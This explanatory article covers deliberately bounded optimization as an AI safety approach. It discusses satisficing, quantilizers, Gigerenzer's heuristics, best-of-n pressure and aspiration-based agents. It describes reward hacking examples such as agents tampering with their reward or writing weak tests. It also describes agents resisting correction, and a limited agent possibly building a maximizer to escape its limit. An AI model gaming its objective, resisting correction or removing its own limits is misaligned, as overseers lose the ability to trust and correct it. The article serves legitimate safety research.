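# Can deliberately bounded or fallible optimization make AI agents safer?

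## What it means to limit an optimizer

In AI safety research, an optimizer is a system that searches among possible actions for one that scores well on some objective. A limited or bounded optimizer is one whose designers have deliberately restricted that search. They may limit how many options it compares, how much confidence it assigns to its model of the world or of its goal, or how far ahead it plans. They do this because nobody knows how to write an objective with no mistakes in it, and an agent that optimizes very hard for a mistaken objective can do great damage.

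An objective that looks harmless can still lead an agent to use ever more resources. Suppose an agent must paint one car pink. Its designers score the result 1 if at least one car is pink at the end and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car earns nothing extra. But the agent can never be quite certain that the car is pink, because the paint might peel or the camera that checks the colour might be faulty. Spraying one car might give a 0.999 chance of success. Painting a spare raises the chance to 0.9999, and posting guards around both raises it a little further. A maximizer, meaning an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score, will take all these steps because its objective doesn't include their effects on other people. It never finishes, because using more steel and energy can always raise the chance slightly.

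Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a more everyday example in an abstract that appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). She described a maximizer whose task is to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A crash doesn't count against its score, so if the most profitable trading plan would cause one, the agent picks that plan over a slightly less profitable one that wouldn't.

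### Objectives, proxies and reward hacking

An objective is the quantity by which an agent ranks outcomes. Because outcomes are rarely certain, a maximizer ranks its actions by expected utility, which it calculates by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, then adding up the results. For an action a with possible outcomes s, EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(s). In the pink car example, V is either 1 or 0, so the expected utility is the probability that a car ends up pink, and the maximizer prefers an action that makes this even slightly more likely.

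The owners of a trading agent want something like profit by ordinary means in a market that goes on working, but what they can measure is the balance of an account. The balance is a proxy objective, the measurable goal an agent gets in place of what its designers want. Proxies often work well. Across the strategies that human traders usually try, a higher balance probably goes with better trading. But a much wider search favours any strategy that produces a high balance, including those that do so without trading well. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is this tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it.

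Reward hacking is scoring highly on the proxy objective in a way the designers would reject. It is much the same as specification gaming, which Google DeepMind (2020) illustrated with a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing. The company's researchers had by then collected around 60 examples from artificial agents. The encyclopedia article *Reward hacking* gives a list of causes that Dario Amodei and colleagues drew up in 2016. The list includes a cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing any mess, and agents that tamper with the physical machinery of their own reward. Goodhart's law is a separate item on the list, so it is one cause of reward hacking, not a synonym for it.

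### Simon and the good-enough choice

The idea that a decision-maker might sensibly stop short of the best option predates AI safety and began as a description of people. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist who also helped found AI, set it out in 1955 in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. He noted that following the expected-utility rule requires a definite payoff for every possible outcome, a consistent ranking of all the payoffs, and a probability for each outcome. He saw no evidence that people carry out these computations in any choice of real complexity. In chess, for example, sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon could get by with examining fewer than 100 by looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position.

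Simon's main example is the sale of a house. The seller settles on an acceptable price, $15,000, and treats every offer as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Simon noted that offers often come one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so "take the first satisfactory offer" is a complete rule. If offers of $16,000 and $25,000 came together, the rule wouldn't choose between them, although any reasonable seller would prefer $25,000. The threshold, which Simon called the aspiration level, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they aren't, so a seller with an unrealistic price eventually lowers it to a realistic one.

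In an appendix, Simon worked out the acceptance price that would maximize the expected sale value. The mathematics is manageable, but the seller needs almost complete information about the probability of every offer in every later period. A seller without that information can settle for what Simon called "a more bumbling kind of rationality", starting with a high acceptance price and adjusting it as offers come in until one is acceptable, without calculating probabilities.

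The word for this, satisficing, came a year later. It blends "satisfy" and "suffice" and means accepting an option that meets a set threshold instead of looking for the best one. Simon's 1956 paper also shifted attention from the chooser to the environment. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, complained that later psychologists had kept only the half of his idea about limited minds. In 1990, Simon compared the actor's computing power and the structure of the task to the two blades of a pair of scissors. A rule that looks crude may suit the environment where it is used, and one cannot tell whether it does by studying the mind alone. The boundary between mind and environment is also somewhat blurred. Simon had pointed out in 1955 that an animal's top speed restricts its options from the inside, as does a limit on computation.

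In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) distinguished two ways to satisfice: finding the best solution for a simplified world, or finding a satisfactory one for a more realistic world. Economists can treat these as roughly equivalent, but they look quite different for safety. An agent that picks the best solution for a simplified world is still a maximizer, and it gives no weight to anything the simplification left out, such as a market crash.

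### Three deliberate limits

Simon's people satisfice because they have to, whereas the proposals in AI safety would have designers deliberately limit machines that could keep searching. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts these proposals by what they restrict. All of them are appealing because they might prevent reward hacking even when nobody detects it during training.

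A limit on the amount of search makes the agent optimize less strongly for its target. The intuition is that an agent must search harder to find a reward hack than to find the behaviour its designers had in mind, so an agent that stops early will mostly stop at the intended behaviour. Satisficers belong here, and so do quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of a trusted spread of actions. (Shah and colleagues themselves expect this kind of limit to cost too much performance to be worthwhile.)

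A limit on certainty keeps the agent from relying entirely on one view of the world. One version has the agent minimize its worst regret, where regret is the gap between its score and the best score it could have achieved had it known the facts. Suppose a delivery robot can take a tunnel, which scores 10 on a dry day and 0 in a flood, or a hill road, which scores 7 in any weather. If the robot puts the chance of a dry day at 90%, the tunnel has an expected score of 9 and a maximizer takes it. But the tunnel's worst regret is 7 points (in a flood), while the hill road's is only 3 (on a dry day), so a robot that minimizes its worst regret takes the hill road. It behaves as though it did not know how likely a flood was. An agent can also be uncertain about its own goal, rather than about facts such as the weather, and learn what people want by watching them. Shah and colleagues discuss that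 idea separately, as a way to get agents to accept correction.

An agent with a limited planning horizon can still search hard, but only for reward that arrives soon. If a coding agent is rewarded for passing tests it wrote itself, it can benefit from writing weak tests and then weak code that passes them. Training that never rewards the test-writing for what happens at the coding stage removes that incentive. When Shah and colleagues wrote, most such methods had not been tried in frontier systems, but a version of this short-horizon training was the notable exception.

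All of these differ from an agent being bad at its job. Harvard Gazette (2026) reported an experiment in which 20 commercial AI models each ran a vending machine for a simulated year. Starting with $500 and a few chips and sodas, they had to find suppliers, buy stock and deal with customers. Eugene Soltes, one of the researchers, said that the agents showed "the same myopic and biased behaviors we associate with people". Their myopia differs from a coding agent's restricted horizon because nobody chose it or decided where it should apply, and nobody can count on finding it in the next model. A weak agent may also still be a maximizer that picks whatever it believes will score highest but does badly because its beliefs are poor.

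Shah and colleagues make a related distinction between misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and mistakes, where the system does not know that harm will follow. For example, an agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. One of their remedies for mistakes is to make the system more capable, which is roughly the opposite of limiting it.

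### Putting a number on optimization

Saying that an agent optimizes "less strongly" is vague without a measure of optimization pressure. The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the distance between the agent's behaviour and some starting distribution, such as the model's behaviour before optimization. It is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over the new behaviour, where P(x) is the new probability of action x and Q(x) is the old one: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

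If a model gives one of two replies with equal probability and training shifts the split to 90% and 10%, the KL divergence from the original model is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. If the trained model always gives the same one of the two, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If a model always gives a reply that it originally gave once in a thousand times, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. KL divergence measures only the size of the change, so a model that always gives a brilliant reply and one that always gives a disastrous reply have the same divergence if the two replies were equally rare at the start.

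Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to apply a controlled amount of this pressure. It draws n answers from a model, scores each with the proxy objective and keeps the one that scores highest. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a trick that makes the proxy score it above every answer without the trick. With a single draw, the user sees a trick answer 1% of the time. With n = 10, the probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, because a trick answer wins whenever at least one is drawn. The probability rises to 63% at n = 100 and to over 99% at n = 500, although the model itself is unchanged.

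The amount of optimization in best-of-n sampling, measured as KL divergence from the model's original distribution, has a simple formula. If all the model's possible answers are ranked by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on it, the best of n draws has density n × uⁿ⁻¹ at position u. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, provided no answers tie. This is about 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.2 for n = 500. Because the divergence grows logarithmically, a small difference in nats can mean a very large difference in the number of draws.

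### Two meanings of "safer"

A limit might make an agent safer by improving its robustness, so that disasters are rarer when its objective is wrong. It might also improve the agent's deference, meaning its willingness to let a human correct it, overrule it or switch it off. Shah and colleagues call a deferential agent corrigible. They warn that agents may not be corrigible by default, because a correction can make an agent less likely to achieve its current goal, which gives it a reason to resist.

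Either property can exist without the other. A trading agent that sticks to ordinary trades is unlikely to crash the market, even if it wouldn't let its owners shut it down. Another agent might stop as soon as its owners told it to, but it could still crash the market in minutes, before they noticed anything was wrong.

People disagree about what limiting an optimizer can achieve and how much performance it sacrifices. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, working in Simon's tradition, hold that simple rules can match or beat elaborate optimization when knowledge is limited, so a limit may not reduce performance at all. Advocates of satisficing machines would have an agent stop once an option clears a set bar. Taylor prefers an agent that chooses randomly among good actions, so that it doesn't pick a strange plan merely for its score. Supporters of short horizons think the worst reward hacks need several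 steps, and would remove the incentive to plan them. Others argue that an agent unsure of what people want has a reason to let them correct it. Critics answer that a limited agent may seek power anyway or remove its limit; MIRI, for example, raised the possibility that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work. Some also worry that buyers will want agents that score higher and ask permission less often, and that developers will supply them.

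## The case that simple rules beat optimization under uncertainty

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, including Henry Brighton and Peter Todd, argue that a simple rule can be more accurate than a full calculation. This is a stronger claim than the usual defense of rules of thumb, which is that they save a lot of effort and lose only a little accuracy. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that a simple rule can be more accurate even for someone with unlimited time and free information. They call this a less-is-more effect, meaning that beyond some point extra information or computation makes predictions worse.

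In *Heuristics*, Neth and Gigerenzer (2015) distinguish risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know all the options, consequences and probabilities, as at a roulette wheel. Neth and Gigerenzer agree that probability theory and statistics are the best tools for such cases. For uncertainty, where people lack some of this knowledge, they recommend simple rules that hold up reasonably well when conditions turn out differently than expected.

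### Take-the-best

The group's best-known rule, take-the-best, is for guessing which of two things scores higher on some quantity. Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested it on the populations of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They described each city by nine yes-or-no facts, or cues, and gave each cue a validity, which is how often the city with the feature is larger across all pairs in which only one city has it. Having a soccer team in the top league has a validity of 87%.

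The cues for Hamburg and Cologne, in order of validity, are these:

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| Top-league soccer team | 0.87 | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity train line | 0.78 | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | yes | no |
| One-letter licence plate code | 0.75 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | yes | yes |
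| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | no | no |
| Formerly in East Germany | 0.51 | no | no |

Someone using take-the-best who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one. If she has heard of both, she goes down the list of cues until one separates them. The first four don't, but Hamburg is a state capital and Cologne isn't, so she picks Hamburg and stops. Hamburg is larger, with 1.65 million people against Cologne's 0.95 million. She never reaches the licence-plate cue, which favours Cologne. Someone who counted the cues favouring each city, a method called tallying, would find five for each and have to guess.

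The rule gets other pairs wrong. When comparing Leipzig and Duisburg, it stops at the second cue and picks Leipzig as the larger city, because Leipzig was once an exposition site and Duisburg wasn't. Duisburg had about 24,000 more people, but the rule ignores the remaining cues, so they can't change the choice.

The recognition step produces a less-is-more effect. Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked 26 Chicago undergraduates which German cities they had heard of, and found that a recognized city was larger than an unrecognized one in about 80% of comparisons, because people tend to hear about big cities. A student who recognizes half the cities and knows nothing else about them will find exactly one familiar city in about half of all pairs. If she picks the familiar city in those pairs and guesses in the rest, she scores 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. If she had heard of all 83 cities, she could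 only guess, and would score 50%.

In the full simulation, which covered people with many levels of knowledge, take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best weight for each cue, was right 65.7% of the time, even though it used the true populations to set its weights. Take-the-best needed an average of 5.9 of the 20 available pieces of information.

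### Why a biased rule can predict better

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain such results by splitting a method's average squared error into parts:

Total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias and variance describe a method's predictions across many samples of data from the same source. Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much the predictions scatter around their average. Noise is the randomness in the thing being predicted, which no method can remove. There are no cross terms because the deviations in them average to zero.

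Suppose a new bakery sells 100 loaves a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the baker wants to predict tomorrow's sales. If she averages the last four days, her prediction is unbiased and has a variance of 20²/4 = 100. She could instead predict 94 every day, which was the average at her old shop. That prediction doesn't depend on the new shop's sales, so its variance is zero and its squared bias is 6² = 36. Day-to-day variation in sales adds 400 to the error of both methods, so the expected squared error is 500 for the four-day average and 436 for the fixed guess. Once she has 12 days of sales to average, the average is more accurate than the fixed guess, because its variance has fallen to 33.

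The same thing happens with more complicated methods. Gigerenzer and Brighton took samples of 30 noisy readings from an invented cubic temperature curve and fitted polynomials to them. A quadratic is biased because it can't reproduce a cubic, but it still predicted better than a degree-10 polynomial. The degree-10 polynomial is flexible enough to match the cubic exactly, but it overfits, meaning that it also fits the noise in the sample.

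### Two contests

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a larger contest in 1999, on 20 datasets. The tasks included guessing which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate and which of two people had more body fat. They fitted each method to half of a dataset and tested its predictions on the other half.

In a review of *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, a book by Gigerenzer's group, Jason Collins reports that regression was correct 77% of the time on data the methods had already seen, compared with 75% for take-the-best. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%. Take-the-best also used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression. When the group asked audiences of decision theorists to predict the outcome, the experienced ones consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

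Collins also reports some results that are less favorable to simple rules. Regression had received only the direction of each cue, and when it could use the actual quantities, it tied with take-the-best at 76%. Bayesian networks, which model how the cues depend on one another, beat take-the-best by three points. The datasets were also tiny by current standards, with only two having more than 100 examples and many having between 10 and 30. A rule that tried the cues in random order scored about three points below regression, so take-the-best's accuracy came partly from its ranking of the cues, not simplicity alone.

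The other famous contest between optimization and a simple rule is in investing. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method that finds the mix of investments with the best balance of expected return and risk. It needs estimates of each asset's expected return and variance, and of the covariance between every pair of assets. That makes 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The equal-split rule, 1/N, puts the same amount into each of N assets and needs no estimates. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Markowitz used 1/N for his own retirement savings.

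DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 optimizing models on seven datasets. Each month, the models used the previous ten years of returns to choose a portfolio for the next month. None was consistently better than 1/N on any of three measures: return relative to risk (the Sharpe ratio), the safe return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio, and the amount of trading. By Gigerenzer and Brighton's count, though, 1/N ranked first of the 15 strategies on the safe-return measure but only fifth on the Sharpe ratio.

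DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated, using figures typical of the US stock market, that the Markowitz method and its extensions would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Gigerenzer has popularized the 500-year figure, but *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, by Collins, warns that the academic record behind it is less clear than the popular story suggests. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and found that 1/N is still hard to beat. The result remains in dispute, however. Bowei Li lists 13 later optimizing rules that supposedly beat 1/N, and points out that when a comparison uses only a few datasets, the choice of data can favour one side.

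### When simple rules win and lose

Simple rules do best when data are few and noisy, because variance is then the largest part of the error that a method can control. Gigerenzer and Brighton attribute take-the-best's advantage to the fact that it ignores how the cues depend on one another. They compared it with a "greedy" version that recalculates each cue's validity in light of the cues already checked. The greedy version provably fits known data better, but take-the-best predicted better in an artificial environment where the cues overlapped heavily. The greedy version predicted better in another environment, where the cues were unrelated. Variance, rather than bias, accounted for almost all of the difference in both cases.

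Ignoring cues can also be harmless when each cue outweighs all the less important ones combined. If the correct weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, take-the-best always gives the same answer as the full weighted sum. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) lists this as one of three conditions under which simple rules decide accurately in linear environments. The other two are forms of dominance. In the simplest form, one option is at least as good as the other on every cue.

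Early studies found that tallying did well against regression when the cues explained no more than half of the variation in the outcome, when there were ten or fewer examples per cue, and when the cues were correlated. Larger samples generally help the more complex method. In *Fast-and-frugal heuristics*, an editorial for a 2026 journal volume, Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer (2025) recommend simple rules to managers as "analytical models of intuition", but they also set out conditions under which the rules perform well or badly.

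### Heuristics as extreme priors

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Parpart, Jones and Love accept that simple rules often beat more complex methods but deny that ignoring information is the reason. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, an assumption about which answers are likely, and adjusts it as data come in. They argue that a simple rule is Bayesian inference with a prior so strong that some of the data can't change it. Ordinary regression is at the other extreme, with practically no prior.

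For tallying they make the argument precise with a variant of ridge regression. This method chooses the cue weights w that minimize

Σ(y − prediction)² + θ × Σw²

where y is the outcome and the second term is a penalty on large weights. The penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that the weights are close to zero, and θ sets the strength of that belief. Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that one knows in advance which direction each cue points. As the prior grows stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero, but the ratios between them approach one. A choice between two options depends only on which has the higher weighted sum, so shrinking every weight by the same factor changes nothing. In the limit all the cues count equally, and that is tallying. A second model, whose prior suppresses information about correlations between cues, does the same for take-the-best.

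They then ran the tallying model on the same 20 datasets with priors of many strengths. A prior of intermediate strength did best on every dataset at every sample size. Ordinary regression also beat tallying, because these simulations gave it the direction of each cue in advance. That suggests tallying won some earlier comparisons because regression got the directions wrong when it had little data.

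The baker can do better by combining her four-day average with the fixed guess of 94 than by using either alone. If she gives the average a weight of w and the guess a weight of 1 − w, her error apart from noise is 100w² + 36(1 − w)². At w = 0.26 this is about 26, compared with 36 for the guess alone and 100 for the average alone.

Defenders of simple rules reply that this works only with the right prior. Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, say that Parpart and colleagues studied basic rules in simplistic problems and assumed a lot of knowledge of possible states and outcomes. In an open world, where nobody can list the outcomes in advance, the optimal answer may not be well defined. The objection has some merit, because the ideal blend for the baker depends on how far 94 is from the true average, which she doesn't know. But she doesn't need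 the exact blend, since any weight on the new data up to about 53% improves on the fixed guess.

The evidence so far favors Parpart and colleagues. The "simplistic" problems they used are the same datasets that made take-the-best famous, so defenders of simple rules can't easily cite those datasets as support and then dismiss them when a tempered model wins. The defenders' reply is stronger for situations with no track record, but neither side's comparisons tested those.

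### Errors about the world and errors in the goal

Fu and Sridharan built simple rules into an AI agent and tested it in a simulated home. The agent had to work out which object a person meant by an incomplete request, such as "Could you switch on ...". It scored each candidate by how well it fitted the current activity, how recently someone had used it, and the user's habits. In one example, after the user asked for a book to be put on the table, the lamp scored 0.42 and the television 0.24, so the agent turned on the lamp. When scores were too close, it was designed to ask the user. The agent outperformed baselines built on the language model GPT-5.1. However, it gave its three considerations weights of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45, so it also illustrates weighing information instead of discarding it.

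This result, like all the others in this line of research, is about predicting accurately. In every contest, the researchers scored the methods on what they wanted to know, such as the true population of a city. However, reward hacking can happen when an agent predicts the world accurately but has the wrong objective.

The two problems do share some mathematics. Both are subject to the optimizer's curse, which means that the option that looks best is probably overestimated. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that are all really worth 50 points, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will be about 75 on average, but the plan will still deliver 50. With only 10 plans, the highest estimate would be about 65. The same effect leads portfolio optimizers to put too much money into assets that happened to do well during the ten years of data.

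Searching more plans can still improve the result, despite the curse. Suppose the true values of the plans also vary, with a standard deviation of 10. The best-looking of 10 plans then has an estimate of about 72 and a true value of about 61. For the best-looking of 100, the figures are about 85 and 68. The wider search leads to more disappointment but finds a better plan. The agent should discount its estimates, as Parpart and colleagues would, rather than search less, and it should discount the least reliable estimates most. If plans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, a familiar plan with an estimate of 60 and an error of 5 has a discounted value of 58, while a strange plan with an estimate of 70 and an error of 30 has a discounted value of 52. The agent should choose the familiar plan. A similar argument supports planning fewer steps ahead when an agent's model of the world is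 poor.

A proxy objective can suffer from the same curse. Developers often train a reward model, a system that predicts how people would rate an answer, and use its score as the proxy. If they have few ratings to train it on, its errors will be partly random, and the answer with the highest score will tend to be one that it overrates. This random error is variance, which more ratings or a stronger prior will reduce. But if the raters prefer flattery to accuracy, the reward model will also have a bias that more ratings can't remove. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi make the related point that language models can look irrational because people judge them by standards that differ from the goals of their training.

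With this kind of error, better knowledge of the world can make matters worse. The objective of Taylor's stock-trading agent doesn't penalize crashes. An accurate model of the market makes the agent more dangerous, because it is more likely to find a profitable plan that causes a crash. With poor estimates, it might have missed that plan.

Take-the-best wouldn't help much here. It limits how much information a person looks at, but they still pick whichever option they think scores higher. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call this last step the "maximizing rule for choice". If the trading agent used take-the-best to compare two plans by profit, and its most valid cue favoured the plan that leads to a crash, it would choose that plan. Relying on one cue could also make a proxy easier to exploit. German cities don't acquire soccer teams to look bigger, but an agent rewarded on a single cue has an incentive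 to produce that cue by any means it can.

The equal-split rule offers more protection, because the agent's forecasts and goals don't affect what it does. A trading agent that had to divide its money equally among 25 ordinary funds could not choose the crash plan, however badly its designers specified its objective. But its safety would depend on whoever chose the funds and the rule, and it would gain nothing from being good at forecasting.

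## The case for stopping at good enough

A trading agent that splits its money equally is protected from a bad objective only because it ignores the objective. Other researchers would keep the objective and have the agent stop once it has done well enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls this mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without trying to gain the last fraction of its score. A mild optimizer would paint one car pink, find the result acceptable and stop.

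Mild optimization is different from low impact, which concerns how much else an agent changes while doing its task. An agent with a low-impact objective can still be a maximizer that searches as hard as it can for the plan with the smallest measured side effects. If the measure had a flaw, such as ignoring everything after the first week, a hard enough search would probably find it. A mild optimizer is less likely to exploit such a flaw, but it might settle on an easy plan with enormous side effects, so Yudkowsky wants agents to have both properties.

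### Capped scores and thresholds

Capping an agent's score is not enough to make it mild. The maximizer in the pink car example has a capped score and still never finishes. If each precaution removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk, the first raises the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009, and the second adds 0.00009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, and the agent loses nothing by using more resources, so it keeps adding precautions.

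Designers could penalize the agent for using resources. With a penalty of 0.0001 per precaution, the agent would take the first one and skip the second. However, designers would then need to set the right penalty for everything the agent might use or damage, and anything they forgot would carry no penalty, so they would be back to the original problem of writing an objective with no mistakes in it.

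A better version puts the threshold on expected utility itself, so that the agent may carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Spraying one car passes easily, and the agent can stop there. But a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes, whatever it does to the neighbourhood. The rule permits mild plans without excluding extreme ones. Simon's house seller didn't have this difficulty, because offers arrived one at a time and he took the first good one. An agent that generates its own plans has no such natural order, and if its planning software happens to list the highest-scoring plan first, the first acceptable plan is the one a maximizer would choose. (Critics add that turning itself into a maximizer would also clear the bar.)

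Designers can also set a threshold too high. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a learning rule that values each option by multiplying its share of past trials by its surplus or shortfall against the threshold. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.6 on average and another pays 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the better machine has a positive value that grows as the agent plays it, so the agent settles there. With a threshold of 0.7, both machines fall short, and playing the better one more often lowers its value. The agent therefore keeps returning to the worse machine and plays the better one only about three-quarters of the time. The paper also examines adjusting the threshold, much as Simon's seller would lower his price.

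### Aiming for a target

Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that designs agents with nothing to maximize. Their goals, called aspirations, are ranges for certain quantities to fall within. For example, a climate-managing system might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. A satisficer, by contrast, still has an objective where more is better, but stops early. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a report on an early version of the idea, illustrates the difference with an apple orchard. If the goal is ten apples, a satisficer aims for at least ten, which allows it to strip the orchard, while an aspiration-based agent aims for ten on average.

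*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* covers the simplest case, in which the expected total of one quantity must equal a target. The agent has a model that gives the probability of each result of each action. Working backward from the end of the task, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could get from each situation and after each action. A target is achievable if it lies between the lowest and highest totals for the starting situation.

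There is a crude way to hit any achievable target: toss a weighted coin once, then either maximize or minimize throughout. An agent with the task of restoring the pre-industrial climate might then choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, and get the right temperature on average. To avoid this, the SatisfIA method passes the target along from step to step:

1. The agent gives each action its own target. This is the current target if the action can achieve it, or otherwise the nearest total that the action can achieve.
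2. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one, and another whose target is no lower.
3. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current one.
4. It acts, sees the result and rescales the target. If the action's target was e in a range from L to H, its relative position was λ = (e − L)/(H − L). The new target has the same relative position in the new situation's range.

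Suppose a household robot has to buy 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, stay at home, or take a bus that has a 2/3 chance of arriving before the market closes. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | Target for the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

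If the robot picks staying and walking as its two candidates, it walks with probability 2.5/3 = 5/6. At the market its target is 3, so it buys one pack. Its expected total is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

If the robot picks staying and the bus, it takes the bus for certain, because the bus matches the target exactly. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so at the market, where the range is 3 to 6, the new target is 3 + 1/4 × 3 = 3.75. The robot buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4. Since it reaches the market two times in three, its expected total is again 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

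The two plans have the same average but different risks. The walking plan leaves the household without apples one time in six and never brings home more than three. The bus plan fails one time in three and brings home six apples one time in six. Deviations from the average mostly cancel out over many weekly errands, but they matter a lot for an action taken only once, such as changing the climate.

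The method provably achieves its target if the target is achievable, the model's probabilities are correct, and the task is finite and never returns to an earlier situation. The proof works backward from the end of the task. The random choice in step 3 preserves the average, and so does the rescaling in step 4, because it is linear. But when step 1 has to move a target to the end of an action's range, the agent becomes a maximizer or a minimizer from then on. For example, the robot that walks must then buy as few apples as it can. One remedy is to calculate the ranges from two moderate ways of behaving instead of the two extremes.

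### Several goals at once

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extended the method to several quantities. In one example, an agent must buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. If it buys *a* apples and *o* oranges for a total of *c* euros, the result is acceptable when *a* + *o* = 10 and *c* ≤ 10. The agent doesn't need an exchange rate between fruit and money, because all acceptable results are equally acceptable. The set of acceptable results must be convex, meaning that any average of two acceptable results is also acceptable.

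The achievable totals form a range when there is one quantity, but a many-sided shape that is hard to compute when there are several. Dima and colleagues therefore use a simpler shape inside it, with one more corner than there are quantities (a triangle for two, a tetrahedron for three). Each corner is the expected result of one fixed way of behaving, called a reference policy. They prove that if any acceptable result is achievable, some choice of reference policies gives a shape that contains an acceptable result. These policies need neither memory nor randomness.

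At each step, the agent freely picks one action from the full list, plus one action in the direction of each corner to counterbalance it. It shifts the set of acceptable results, shrinking it where necessary, to fit the shape for each action. It then calculates the mix of actions that makes the freely chosen one as likely as possible while keeping the expected result acceptable. Dima and colleagues prove that a suitable mix always exists.

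They also show that the calculation is manageable. Preparation time grows linearly with the number of possible combinations of situation, action and result. Time per step grows linearly with the number of actions and polynomially with the number of quantities, d. They couldn't prove how long it takes to find the reference policies. In random test environments with two actions per step, the number of attempts seemed to grow linearly with d. If the policies pointed in random directions, the expected number would be 2d + 1, or seven for three quantities. These tests measured computing effort, not whether the agents would do less harm.

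### Choosing among acceptable plans

The quantities can also be probabilities. The designers of the car-painting agent could require at least a 0.95 chance of a pink car and at most a 0.001 chance that anyone gets hurt, but they would still have to think of every harm worth listing.

Replacing the minimum with an exact target wouldn't rule out the extreme plan either. Suppose the chance of a pink car must be exactly 0.95, and posting guards around two cars gives a 0.9999 chance. The agent can carry out that plan with about 95.01% probability and otherwise do nothing. So any safety has to come mainly from how the agent chooses among the many ways of meeting its target.

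Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for this choice. One is to stay close to a default policy, perhaps learned from people doing similar tasks, as measured by KL divergence. Another is to avoid situations with a high "disordering potential", which is the greatest unpredictability the agent could cause if it malfunctioned or tried to cause chaos. They measure this by entropy, the average of −ln P over everything that might happen. If each available action ends the task with no randomness in the result, the disordering potential is the natural logarithm of the number of actions, about 0.7 nats for two actions and 6.9 for a thousand. An agent that avoids high values therefore has some reason not to acquire options it doesn't need.

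Minimizing any of these criteria would make the agent an optimizer again, with a new proxy objective. Heitzig's team studied an agent that must have fourteen apples after a week and can harvest or eat up to six a day. They tried two simple penalties, both limited to one step ahead, that they hoped would discourage extreme actions. Minimizing one made the agent harvest the maximum on the first two days, while minimizing the other made it do nothing for four days and then harvest two, six and six apples on the last three.

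Dima and colleagues therefore use the criteria only to adjust how likely the agent is to choose each action. They add the criteria into a penalty g, and the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−βg), where β sets how strongly the penalty counts. With β = 1, an action with a penalty of 3 is about seven times less likely than one with a penalty of 1, but the agent still sometimes chooses it. They argue that a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way, which is also the idea behind quantilizers. Their argument is reassuring only if most of the acceptable actions are harmless.

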